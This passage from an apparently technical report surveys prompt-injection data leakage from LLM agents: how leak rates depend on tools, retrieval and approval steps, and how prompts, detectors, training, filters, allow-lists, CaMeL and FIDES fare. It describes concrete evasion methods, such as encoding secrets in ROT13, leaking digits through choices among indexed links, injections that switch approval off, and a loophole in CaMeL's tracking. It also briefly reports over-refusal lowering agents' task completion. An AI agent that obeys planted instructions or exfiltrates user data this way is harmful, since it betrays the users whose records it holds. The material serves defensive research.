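The result also depends on whether the application has a tool that can send data out. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested four agent systems, now old, with instructions planted in text that the agents read. All four tried to follow the instructions, but only the computer-use agent ran in an environment that let it send the data. A test that counted only data received by the attacker would have found no leak in the other three. If their developers later added a tool that could send data, the same behaviour would cause a leak. A tester should therefore count attempted calls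 as well as completed ones, and repeat the test whenever the set of tools changes.

### How much private data the application retrieves

Retrieval depth is the number of private records an application puts into the context for each query. Huang and colleagues tested depths of one, two and four in their tool experiment, with a store of five records and 90 trials for each combination of model and depth. Each cell gives the figures for depths one, two and four, in that order. The last column, calculated from their rates, gives the average number of records leaked per query.

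| Model | Complete-leak rate | Any-leak rate | Records leaked per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1, 2, 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100%, 40%, 39% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1, 1.4, between 2.2 and 3.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73%, 23%, 21% | 73%, 24%, 21% | 0.73, 0.48, 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36%, 22%, 8% | 36%, 22%, 8% | 0.36, 0.44, 0.31 |

The table leaves out Qwen3.5-Plus, whose rates varied widely between tests.

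Selecting more records makes a complete leak less likely, as it did when the application retrieved documents. If a model leaks each record independently with a probability of 70%, the complete-leak rate is 70% with one record, 49% with two and 24% with four, while the average number of leaked records rises from 0.7 to 2.8. Similarly, GPT-4o leaked something in every trial but usually left out at least one record when the context held two or more.

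MiniMax-M2.5 behaved differently. Its any-leak rate fell along with its complete-leak rate, so it leaked in fewer trials when it had more records to leak. Huang and colleagues don't explain why. A request for several secrets may be more likely to trigger a refusal than a request for one, but they did not test this. When the model leaked at depth four, it leaked all four records, and the attacker got slightly more data per query than at depth one.

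The total number of records leaked over a whole series of queries also rose with depth. At depth one, the 30 queries selected only three different records, so the attacker could not have extracted the other two. At depths two and four, the queries selected all five. The attacker recovered an average of 3, 4.3 and 5 records from MiniMax-M2.5 at depths one, two and four. A developer who chose the depth with the lowest complete-leak rate would choose depth four, which exposed the most records.

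In one memory test, with a store of 200 records, every model leaked every selected record at depths of two, four and six, so the rates didn't change. But the number of different records the attacker recovered in 30 queries doubled, from 34 at depth two to 55 at depth four and 68 at depth six.

The rule for choosing records also affects how much leaks. Huang and colleagues compared a rule based on edit distance (how many changes turn one text into another) with one based on shared words. In the tool experiment, the edit-distance rule selected all five records over a series of queries, while the shared-words rule selected only two, so the attacker could get no more than two from any model. That limit applies only to these 30 queries, since an attacker who used different words might have reached the other three records.

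The any-leak rate also fell with the shared-words rule, from 29% to 23% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 32% to 21% for MiniMax-M2.7. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the retrieval rule affects how strongly a channel leaks. But each rate comes from 90 trials, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The store stayed the same size in the tool experiment. In the document experiment, it grew from two documents to five, with two still selected per query. GPT-4o's any-leak rate rose from 48% to 80%, whereas MiniMax-M2.5's complete-leak rate fell from 51% to 23%. Each published query is for a particular document, such as a supplier contract. With only two documents in the store, many queries were probably for one that wasn't there, which would explain GPT-4o's lower rate. A very small store can therefore make an application look safer than it is.

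For the support assistant, a tester could vary the number of customer records in the context from one to ten, using the same queries each time. Every record needs its own account number, so the tester can count the customers affected as well as the trials that leaked.

### Whether the user has to approve a call

An approval step pauses the application until the user accepts or rejects the model's proposed action. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight widely used but unnamed coding agents handle this step. Four of the agents had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and one ran it without asking the user. The same agent could read files anywhere on the user's computer without approval, so an injected instruction could make it open a private file and send the contents out in a web address.

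Another agent always asked for approval before using its built-in fetch tool, but let each extension set whether its own tools needed approval. Seven of the ten most-installed extensions that provided tools did not ask for it, including a web search extension published by Microsoft. Two people with the same agent, model and settings could therefore have different leak rates if only one of them had installed an extension.

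An attacker could also get around approval. Lee and colleagues found several ways:

- One agent kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit itself, so an injected instruction could turn approval off.
- One let the model state whether a command needed approval, and an injection could change the answer.
- One displayed diagrams that loaded images from the web, which sent data to the image's host without any tool call for the user to approve.

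In four of the eight agents, they obtained files from across the user's computer without any approval. The agents were 2025 versions, and the vendors have since fixed some of the flaws.

Many applications still run tool calls without requiring approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a survey of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect models to MCP tools, found that 32 had no approval step for destructive calls such as deletions. Seven of the development kits offered one but left it off by default. The survey did not cover calls that send data, but software that doesn't require approval to delete a file probably doesn't require it to send one either.

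Describing a test as "approval on" is too vague, because products request approval at different moments. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some request it once for a whole plan, and others only when an action would cross a sandbox boundary. A user who sees each tool call in full could notice an account number in a web address, but a user who approves a plan can't, because the model hasn't written the call's arguments yet.

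Requiring users to approve tool calls reduces leakage only if they reject the calls that leak data. To measure how often they do, a tester can run the attacks with approval off and save every call that would have needed approval. The tester then mixes these calls with ordinary ones and asks employees which they would accept. If 20% of attacks produce a leaking call and employees accept 75% of those calls, the leak rate with approval is 15%. The tester should also report how many ordinary calls the employees rejected, because rejecting every call would reduce the leak rate to zero, but employees could not work that way.

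### Live applications

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports attempts to extract the system prompts of 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested the applications as they found them, without the control over conditions that a laboratory test allows. They took their questions from open-source security communities and sent each one ten times.

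Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked, 1,064 in total. Where possible, Yang and colleagues asked the developer to confirm that the text was genuine. Otherwise, they required that at least seven of ten replies have consistent content and that two researchers agree. This is good evidence but not proof, since a model can repeatedly produce similar made-up instructions. An application counted as leaking if at least one question worked reliably, so the percentages aren't success rates for a single question.

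GPT Store applications run inside ChatGPT, and at least 81% of those tested leaked, since 81% was the lowest rate on any platform. Yet ChatGPT leaked none of the secrets in Rahman and Kim's tests. In the live applications, the attacker typed the questions and wanted the developer's instructions, whereas Rahman and Kim's attacker wrote a web page and wanted something the user had said. A claim that a product resists leaks therefore means little without a description of the attacker and the data.

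About 52% of the applications that leaked, or roughly 550, had an instruction against disclosing the prompt. This doesn't show whether such instructions help, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had one. The leak rate among applications with an instruction was between about 80%, if all 136 had one, and 100%, if none did. In the first case, every application without an instruction leaked.

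These leaks came through the reply, but they can also compromise an application's tools. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had put the access key for a map service in the system prompt so that the model could use it in tool calls. Anyone who extracted the prompt also got the key and could call the map service directly, at the developer's expense and without using the application again.

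Access secrets such as keys appeared in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. Another 5.1% contained workflow details, such as how the application called its tools and what inputs they took, which can help an attacker write a more accurate injection. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let an attacker use details from the prompt to misuse a URL-reading tool and steal configuration files.

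The application's code can add a key when the call runs, as it can with any other argument it already knows. To check that the key stays out of the model's context, a tester can plant a made-up key and search every channel for it. If the key appears in any text the model wrote, it has entered the context somewhere.

### Repeats, retries and silent updates

A single run can miss tasks that leak only occasionally, so repeating each task helps to find them. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of first runs, but 46.0% of tasks leaked in at least one of the five. If every task had been equally likely to leak on each run, the second figure would have been 86%, so the tasks must have differed a great deal in how likely they were to leak, as they did in CAISI's test.

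Automatic retries give a model more chances within a single trial. In a check on the document experiment, Huang and colleagues raised the number of retries from one to two. MiniMax-M2.7's complete-leak rate rose from 21% to 36%, while its any-leak rate rose only from 98% to 100%. Tests with different retry settings could therefore produce similar any-leak rates but different complete-leak rates.

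Updates to a hosted model are harder to control because the provider may not announce them. A tester can detect some of them by running a few check pages at the start and end of each day, including pages that have always caused a leak and pages that never have. If a page that caused a leak in 20 of 20 trials then fails to cause one five times in a row, something has probably changed, and the earlier results may no longer apply.

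Each published leak rate should come with a record of these conditions:

- whether the test used a finished product or the API, the full system prompt if known, and which safeguards were on;
- the framework, its version, any extensions, and which tools could really send data;
- the attacker's position and the channels that the test recorded;
- the kind of private data, the number of records retrieved, the retrieval rule and the size of the store;
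- when the application asked for approval, what the user could see, and how the real or simulated user responded;
- the number of runs per task, the number of automatic retries, and the setting that controls the model's randomness;
- the model's full version name, the dates of the test, and the results of the check pages.

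## Reducing leakage by recognising it: prompts, detectors, training and filters

The easiest measures to add against leakage all depend on recognising either the attacker's instruction when it arrives or the secret before it leaves. In the support assistant, the developer could put a warning in the system prompt, run a detector on each web page before the model reads it, use a model trained to ignore instructions in web pages, or add a filter that searches outgoing calls for the account number. Restricting where data can go, or what the model can see, doesn't depend on this recognition.

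### Protective prompts

A protective prompt tells the model not to disclose private data. It takes minutes to write and needs no new software. Huang and colleagues added one to their tool experiment and measured the any-leak rate again:

| Model and channel | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, echoed results | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, arguments | 99% | 46% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, echoed results | 37% | 12% |
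| MiniMax-M2.7, arguments | 27% | 19% |

The researchers present this as a small check, not a study of defences, and don't report whether the prompt interfered with ordinary work. If each rate comes from 150 trials, as seems likely from the percentages, the last drop could be due to chance.

At GPT-4o's 20% leak rate, a persistent attacker would still get most of the data. If each leak reveals both selected records, 30 queries would expose about 4.6 of the five records, by the same calculation used earlier for MiniMax-M2.5.

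A few words can change a prompt's effect. Rahman and Kim replaced their general policy against disclosure with one that listed specific behaviours, such as signing, encoding, logging or appending the secret, and added a catch-all forbidding them "in any form". GPT-4o's leak rate on the disguised pages fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they removed the catch-all and kept the list, the rate was 48.8%. Apparently the model didn't extend the listed prohibitions to similar behaviour. Rahman and Kim also tried new disguises, but these failed even against the weaker policy, so the tests couldn't show whether the catch-all would stop a new attack that would otherwise succeed.

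Their secret had no legitimate use, so a total ban on sharing it blocked no legitimate work. The support assistant has to put account numbers in tickets, so its policy would need an exception for the ticketing system. An attacker could then write a page that makes another server look like part of that system, much as some of the disguised pages did. In Fu and Fu's study, too, a privacy instruction greatly reduced oversharing but also made the models complete fewer tasks.

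Fixed test prompts can make a protective prompt look much stronger than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack according to how the defence responds. The researchers put three made-up secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. Another copy of the model sent ten messages per round, kept the five most successful and rewrote them for the next round. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

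Plain rules against disclosure lasted until round 49, when the attacker obtained nearly everything. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84, ranking the developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and repeating the rules at the end of the prompt lasted until round 277. Each figure appears to come from a single campaign, so the order may be partly luck. The secrets came out suddenly, after a long period in which almost nothing the attacker tried worked. With the repeated rules, only a fragment of the instructions had leaked in the first 25 rounds, or 250 messages.

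When Deep and colleagues combined all the prompt defences with screening of the user's messages, only 23 of 5,000 messages caused any leak. The worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each complete secret adds 0.30, so by their scoring the combination protected all three secrets. This result is an exception to their conclusion that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke.

Prompts do no better against instructions planted in the content an agent reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two well-known prompting techniques on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. One marks part of the context with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both techniques.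 A typical successful attack presented the harmful action as a step needed to finish the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

### Separate detectors

A detector is a second model or classifier that examines text before the main model acts on it. Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o mini only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 pages they tried with disguised or plain instructions, including wordings that GPT-4o had followed every time. It also flagged all 30 pages with instructions to encode the secret in ways their output filter couldn't read, and it flagged no clean pages.

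The detector's prompt described the attack it was tested on, which gave it an advantage. The main model also resisted the attack when its policy described the same behaviours, so part of the detector's success may come from the description rather than from using a separate model. Rahman and Kim call the 100% an upper bound and did not test pages designed to fool the detector.

Nasr and colleagues did run such a test on four detectors. Their automated attacker could see whether each detector had raised an alarm and how confident it was. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. An attacker who publishes a web page wouldn't normally see a detector's alarms or confidence scores, but could practise on their own copy of the same product.

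Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires an extra step. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless messages. If the support assistant reads 10,000 pages a month and one is malicious, even a 1% false-alarm rate would have staff checking about 100 harmless pages for every real attack, and they might soon stop checking carefully.

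Another kind of detector checks the agent's behaviour instead of the text's wording. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in those results. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked. With that knowledge, the attacker wrote injections that had no effect when the agent was summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

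Some developers report better results. According to *PIShield* (2025), its detector, which reads a model's internal activity, rarely missed injections optimised to evade it, perhaps because an injection can't easily be both inconspicuous and effective. But the detector's developers designed those attacks themselves, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also shown near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences more than half the time.

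A detector also has to raise its alarm in time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. Someone testing the support assistant could use the same rule, since an alarm raised after the post tool has run can't undo the leak of the customer's record.

### Training a model to ignore injected text

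SecAlign, published in 2025, aims to train the model itself to distinguish instructions from data. Each training example combines a user's request with data that contains an injected request. It also includes two answers, a good one that responds to the user's request and a bad one that follows the injection. Training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. The model receives untrusted data in a separate, labelled part of its context.

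Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The defended model ignored a standard injection every time in their positive control, but it leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the disguised pages. The ordinary model leaked it in 21.2% of trials, or 38.8% when it received the page in the separate part of its context. SecAlign clearly did not prevent the leaks, but these differences are too small and too dependent on single runs to show that it increased them.

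In fairness to SecAlign, its developers had trained it on text tasks, not on an agent that guards a secret while using tools, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. A later version, Meta-SecAlign, was intended for agents too and had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96% with an adaptive attack.

Two of SecAlign's developers and three other researchers have since proposed a replacement in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They accept that adaptive attacks defeat Meta-SecAlign and attribute the failure to its training, which used only weak, fixed attacks and kept the model too close to the original, undefended one.

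The second cause is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let *A* be the odds that the model in training gives the good answer rather than the bad one when the data is poisoned, and let *B* be the original model's odds. Both methods minimise

−log σ(*β* log(*A*/*B*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as *A*/*B* rises, and each example has less influence on training once *A*/*B* is large. In SecAlign, *B* is the original model's odds on the poisoned data. In SecPO, it is the original model's odds on the same data without the injection.

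Suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one on a poisoned page, but 1,000 times as likely to give the good answer as the bad one on the clean page. With SecAlign, *A*/*B* reaches 10 when the new model is still 10 times as likely to give the bad answer. With SecPO, *A*/*B* reaches 10 only when the new model is 10,000 times as likely to give the good answer. Training with SecPO therefore keeps changing the model on examples where training with SecAlign would have nearly stopped.

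To deal with the weak training attacks, Chen and colleagues had another LLM attack the model during training. For each example it tried 240 injections, improving them in 30 rounds, and the model learned from the best. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. They then reused the injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
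|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, success within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,838 varied agent tasks, attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

This is a large improvement with no visible loss of usefulness. The 8.8% is seven of 80 cases, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%. Both changes mattered. On a separate instruction-following test, stronger training attacks alone reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss function reduced it to 13.3%.

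Most of these tests measure hijacking in general, but some concern data theft. In one, three tools returned text containing the same instruction to email the user's address to an outsider. The Meta-SecAlign model sent the address, but the SecPO model did not. In another, the attacker wrote instructions on an image to extract private information from the system prompt. The attack always succeeded against the undefended and Meta-SecAlign models within 1,600 attempts, but never against the SecPO model, even though its training included no images.

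The attacks that still succeed against SecPO often present an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the job. They resemble Rahman and Kim's disguised pages, which Chen and colleagues did not test. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on the varied agent tasks, the model also did what the user had asked, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

An attacker can also delay the harmful action. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes injections that wait for a trigger, such as the user saying thanks, so a test that ends after one reply would miss them. Meta-SecAlign with 70 billion parameters reduced the success rate of immediate attacks from 18.7% to zero, but 11.8% of the delayed attacks still worked on the next turn. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the trigger arrived in a genuine message from the user.

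Training has other limits. SecPO assumes that the application correctly labels untrusted text and that the user is honest, so it wouldn't necessarily protect a public support assistant from dishonest customers. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly with the models' reasoning turned off. A developer needs access to a model's weights to train it, so anyone using a hosted model depends on the provider to do this.

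Longer training can also make a model less useful without making it much safer, as *RAISED* (2026), a comparison of training methods, found with a version of SecAlign on Google's Gemma. A model can also become too cautious. Chen and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark that requires them to act on what they read. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and they found that excessive refusals explained much of the difference.

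### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's output before the application sends or displays it. The simplest kind searches for the exact secret. It is fast, and instructions in a web page cannot override it.

Deep and colleagues report that such a filter, alone or with other defences, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also checked for leaks by exact matching. If the model had written a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the check would have recorded no leak. They acknowledge that both the filter and the check miss paraphrases and encoded text.

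Rahman and Kim avoided this problem by scoring leaks with a program that could decode every encoding in the test. They kept one of their successful disguises, varied the form in which the page asked for the secret, and ran 20 trials of each form. One filter searched for the exact secret. A second, "normalising" filter first undid the encodings the researchers had expected.

| Form of the secret | No filter | Exact filter | Normalising filter |
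|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Five encodings the second filter could undo | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Three encodings it could not undo | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The exact filter reduced the overall leak rate from 56.7% to 50.0%. All of the reduction came from the plain-text trials, since the filter stopped none of the encoded secrets. The normalising filter stopped every encoding its developers had anticipated. All of its remaining leaks came from ROT13, a letter substitution that they had not anticipated and that had worked in every trial.

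When asked directly to encode the secret, GPT-4o succeeded with five of six methods, so its ability limits this attack only slightly. A developer can add each newly discovered encoding to the filter, but an attacker needs only one that the filter misses.

A message can also carry data without containing any recognisable secret, as with the agent that leaked one bit by choosing between normal wordings. Metere points out that images and sound can hide even more data, because small changes to them are hard for people to notice.

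A monitor could instead track the model's internal activity while it encodes the text. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this on 126 scenarios in which agents sent out data. Given one covert leak and one harmless case, the monitor would rank the leak as more suspicious about 92% of the time, compared with about 52%, close to chance, for a detector that used only the output. However, the false-alarm rate for harmless encoding ranged from 0% on one Qwen model to 100% on Phi-3.5, so a developer would have to test the monitor on each model. The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which most hosted models don't provide.

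Blocking a message can also reveal information. Suppose a customer asks a public version of the assistant to repeat four-digit codes one at a time, and the filter blocks only the secret one. The customer can find the secret in at most 10,000 attempts, even if the model has no information about which code is correct. A filter that blocks exact matches of short secrets therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

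### Where recognition still helps

These measures work best when nobody is trying to evade them. An assistant that overshares by accident is unlikely to write an account number backwards, so an exact filter can catch keys, account numbers and email addresses in ordinary traffic. But the filter will miss a reworded note about a dispute, and it needs separate rules for each tool.

They also stop many attackers who publish the same page for every AI system that might read it. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for this purpose, although they beat every one they tested. A determined attacker may only have to spend a little more. The average successful attack on Chen and colleagues' defended model cost $34.90 in model fees, up from $5.92 on the undefended one. That increase could deter someone who wants one customer's email address, but not someone who expects to steal a whole database.

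Failed attacks can serve as warnings. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed hundreds of messages to defeat even the weakest protective prompt. A company that noticed the first few dozen could suspend the account before anything important leaked. This works against an attacker who uses the company's application directly, but not against one who perfects a malicious web page on their own copy of the application and publishes only the final version.

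Combining measures can help, but multiplying their failure rates gives too optimistic an estimate. If a detector misses 10% of malicious pages and the model obeys 20% of them, 2% would succeed if the two failures were independent. They usually aren't, because a page that reads like routine office work is more likely both to be missed by the detector and to be obeyed by the model. Nasr and colleagues could still beat combinations of several detectors. To measure how often attacks succeed against the support assistant, a tester should run the model on the pages that the detector misses, then let the attacker adapt to the whole system.

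## Reducing leakage by limiting destination, access and rate

Prompts, detectors and filters fail when an attacker finds a wording or encoding they don't catch. A developer can avoid this weakness by limiting where data may go, what the model can see while it reads untrusted text, or how much data may leave in a given time. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so the wording of a web page has no effect on them. The limits usually reduce the application's usefulness more than the other defences do, and they still allow small leaks.

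### Allow-lists

With an allow-list, the application runs a tool call only if its destination is on the list, regardless of what the message contains. A secret in ROT13 passed Rahman and Kim's output filter every time, but an allow-list containing only the trusted host would block that request, even if the secret were encoded differently or split across several calls. They report a leak rate of 0% for this defence. That figure follows from their definition of a leak, not from trials, and it covers only the posting tool, since an allow-list doesn't stop a secret from leaking in the reply.

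The guarantee also depends on how the application checks addresses. Two of the disguised pages used servers whose names contained part of the trusted server's name, so a check that only searched the address for that text could let them through. The application has to compare the whole host name in every component that can send data, including the one that loads images.

A list of allowed destinations is more restrictive when the application needs to reach many places. The support assistant's post tool only has to update the ticketing system, so a list with one entry blocks nothing it needs. The fetch tool has to open whatever page an employee asks about, so a short list would make it nearly useless. Rahman and Kim say that their artificial task can't show how often real applications need only a fixed set of destinations. A developer can check their own application by counting the legitimate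 requests in a month of logs that a proposed list would have blocked.

An allowed site can also relay data to an attacker, as Google Forms and a Microsoft Teams service did in earlier attacks. The list of allowed sites should therefore name a particular account or form where possible. The application's code should also supply the access key, so that the model can't use somebody else's.

Even with a perfect list of allowed destinations, the choice of destination can leak information. By Metere's limit for permitted operations, a tool with three fixed destinations and no free text leaks at most 2 bits per call to an observer who sees all three. An attacker who sees only one destination learns only whether a request arrived, which is at most 1 bit.

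### Checking the whole address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough for ChatGPT. Many trusted sites have redirects, so a link can begin at an approved domain and end at an attacker's server. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people may learn to click through them without thinking.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

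1. A crawler records public web addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the model tries to open a page or load an image, other software looks for the full address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the page or image loads automatically.
4. If it isn't, the agent tries a different site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

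This works because an address made up to hold a customer's account number didn't exist before the conversation, so the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it. The check protects only against unnoticed leaks through the address itself, and OpenAI doesn't claim that passing it makes a page's content trustworthy. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers navigation in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, and the user may see the information before it is sent. Legitimate addresses that the crawler hasn't found also fail the check, and these probably include many new pages and personal links.

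The model can still leak information by choosing among indexed addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a version of the one-link-per-letter trick that worked on Claude, using 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. A larger site could supply thousands of pages. A thousand are enough to send three digits per visit, so a nine-digit account number would take three visits.

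Embrace The Red suggests caching pages or blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session. This would stop an attacker from reusing the same page for every 7 in the account number. But an attacker with 90 indexed pages could assign ten to each position in the number, one for each possible digit, and never need to have a page visited twice. Limiting the number of pages per task would reduce the leak more reliably.

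Some products may also not use the check. For example, OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

### Separating the planner from the reader

If destinations must stay open, a developer can keep private data away from the model that reads untrusted text. Rahman and Kim tested this by splitting an agent into a reader and a planner, both running Llama 3.1. The reader summarised the web page without access to the secret. The planner held the secret and wrote the tool call, but never saw the page.

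The split agent leaked in none of 80 trials with the disguised pages, compared with 21.2% for the same model without any defence. It also leaked in none of 30 trials with encodings. Much of this result follows from the design, because the reader doesn't have the secret and so can't reveal it. The planner still could, and Rahman and Kim mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials. That is hard to reconcile with their report of no leaks in 100 trials with openly worded attacks.

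They put the agent's usefulness at 90%, since nine of ten summaries of clean pages named the page's main subjects. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The task also suited the split between planner and reader, because the planner didn't need to know what the page contained. But if an employee asks the support assistant to open a ticket only when the page's author wants a refund, the planner needs some information from the page to decide. If the employee asks whether the page matches the customer's record, the reader needs the record too, so the page and the record are no longer kept apart.

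### CaMeL: a program with restrictions on its data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the split into a fuller system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a two-model design that Willison had proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of little progress. CaMeL works in five steps:

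1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
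4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags of the arguments. If the call would break the policy, the interpreter can ask the user to confirm it.

For a request to summarise the page and add the result to the customer's ticket, the program might look like this:

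```
page = fetch(address_from_employee)
summary = reader("Summarise this page", page)
post(ticketing_system, summary + account_number)
```

An instruction on the page can change the summary, but it can't add a fourth line, because the planning model wrote the program before the page was fetched. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes checking such programs before they run, notes that an injection can alter only the value of a variable. The text in the last line also carries the account number's restrictions, so a policy can block sending it to the page's author. Encoding the number wouldn't help an attacker, because the encoded value keeps the same restrictions.

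*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request or removing unneeded tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. The drop is larger when the policies are strict. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks CaMeL completed. A developer should therefore ask whether a published score includes those checks. Without the checks, the page's author still can't redirect the program, but the quarantined model can put the wrong data into a call that the program was going to make anyway.

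CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes a task to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, then used a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three agents ran CaMeL, without data policies. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

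They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In tests of five models on a larger set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, although the drop was small for the strongest models.

### Leaks through branches, errors and time

CaMeL's programs, like other generated code, can reveal a private fact through what they do, for example by fetching a page only when a customer has an open dispute. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's developers examined this kind of leak, errors that change what the program does next, and a leak that uses a clock. CaMeL's strict mode also restricts actions that depend on private conditions, and its programs can't access a clock.

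Garby and colleagues found a gap in the strict tracking. Imagine a program with two variables, A and B, which both start as true and public:

1. If the customer has a dispute, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
3. If B is true, fetch a page.

If there is a dispute, the first step makes A false and marks it as private. The program then skips the change to B, so B stays true and public, and the interpreter allows the fetch. If there is no dispute, A stays true, B becomes false and there is no fetch. The page's owner therefore learns whether there is a dispute. The interpreter doesn't prevent this leak because it adds a restriction to B only if the program changes B.

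An attacker who plants instructions in a page would have trouble exploiting this gap, because the planning model never reads the page. A dishonest user of a public assistant has a better chance, because the planning model reads the user's request.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs the interpreter inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks the loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. About 30 attempts would be enough to reveal a nine-digit account number. A fixed limit on retries is a simple way to reduce this leak.

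Controls on tool calls can't prevent leaks that don't involve the program. *PolicySniff* studies an observer who runs software on the same graphics processor as the agent's model and measures how long that software takes. The observer uses these timings to try to infer which policy the agent is working under, without an injection or a visible tool call.

### Information-flow labels

Labels can also protect an ordinary agent that chooses its next step after seeing each result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, FIDES, built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the model writes gets the combined labels of everything in its context. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla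 may read what the model writes with both in its context. If either document is untrusted, so is the new text.

The application checks these labels before a tool call, using two main policies:

- **Trusted action.** A call with important consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- **Permitted flow.** Data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

The second policy limits the harm an injected instruction can do, though the instruction can still cause a call. In the support assistant, the page's author might get the model to post public text, but not the customer's record.

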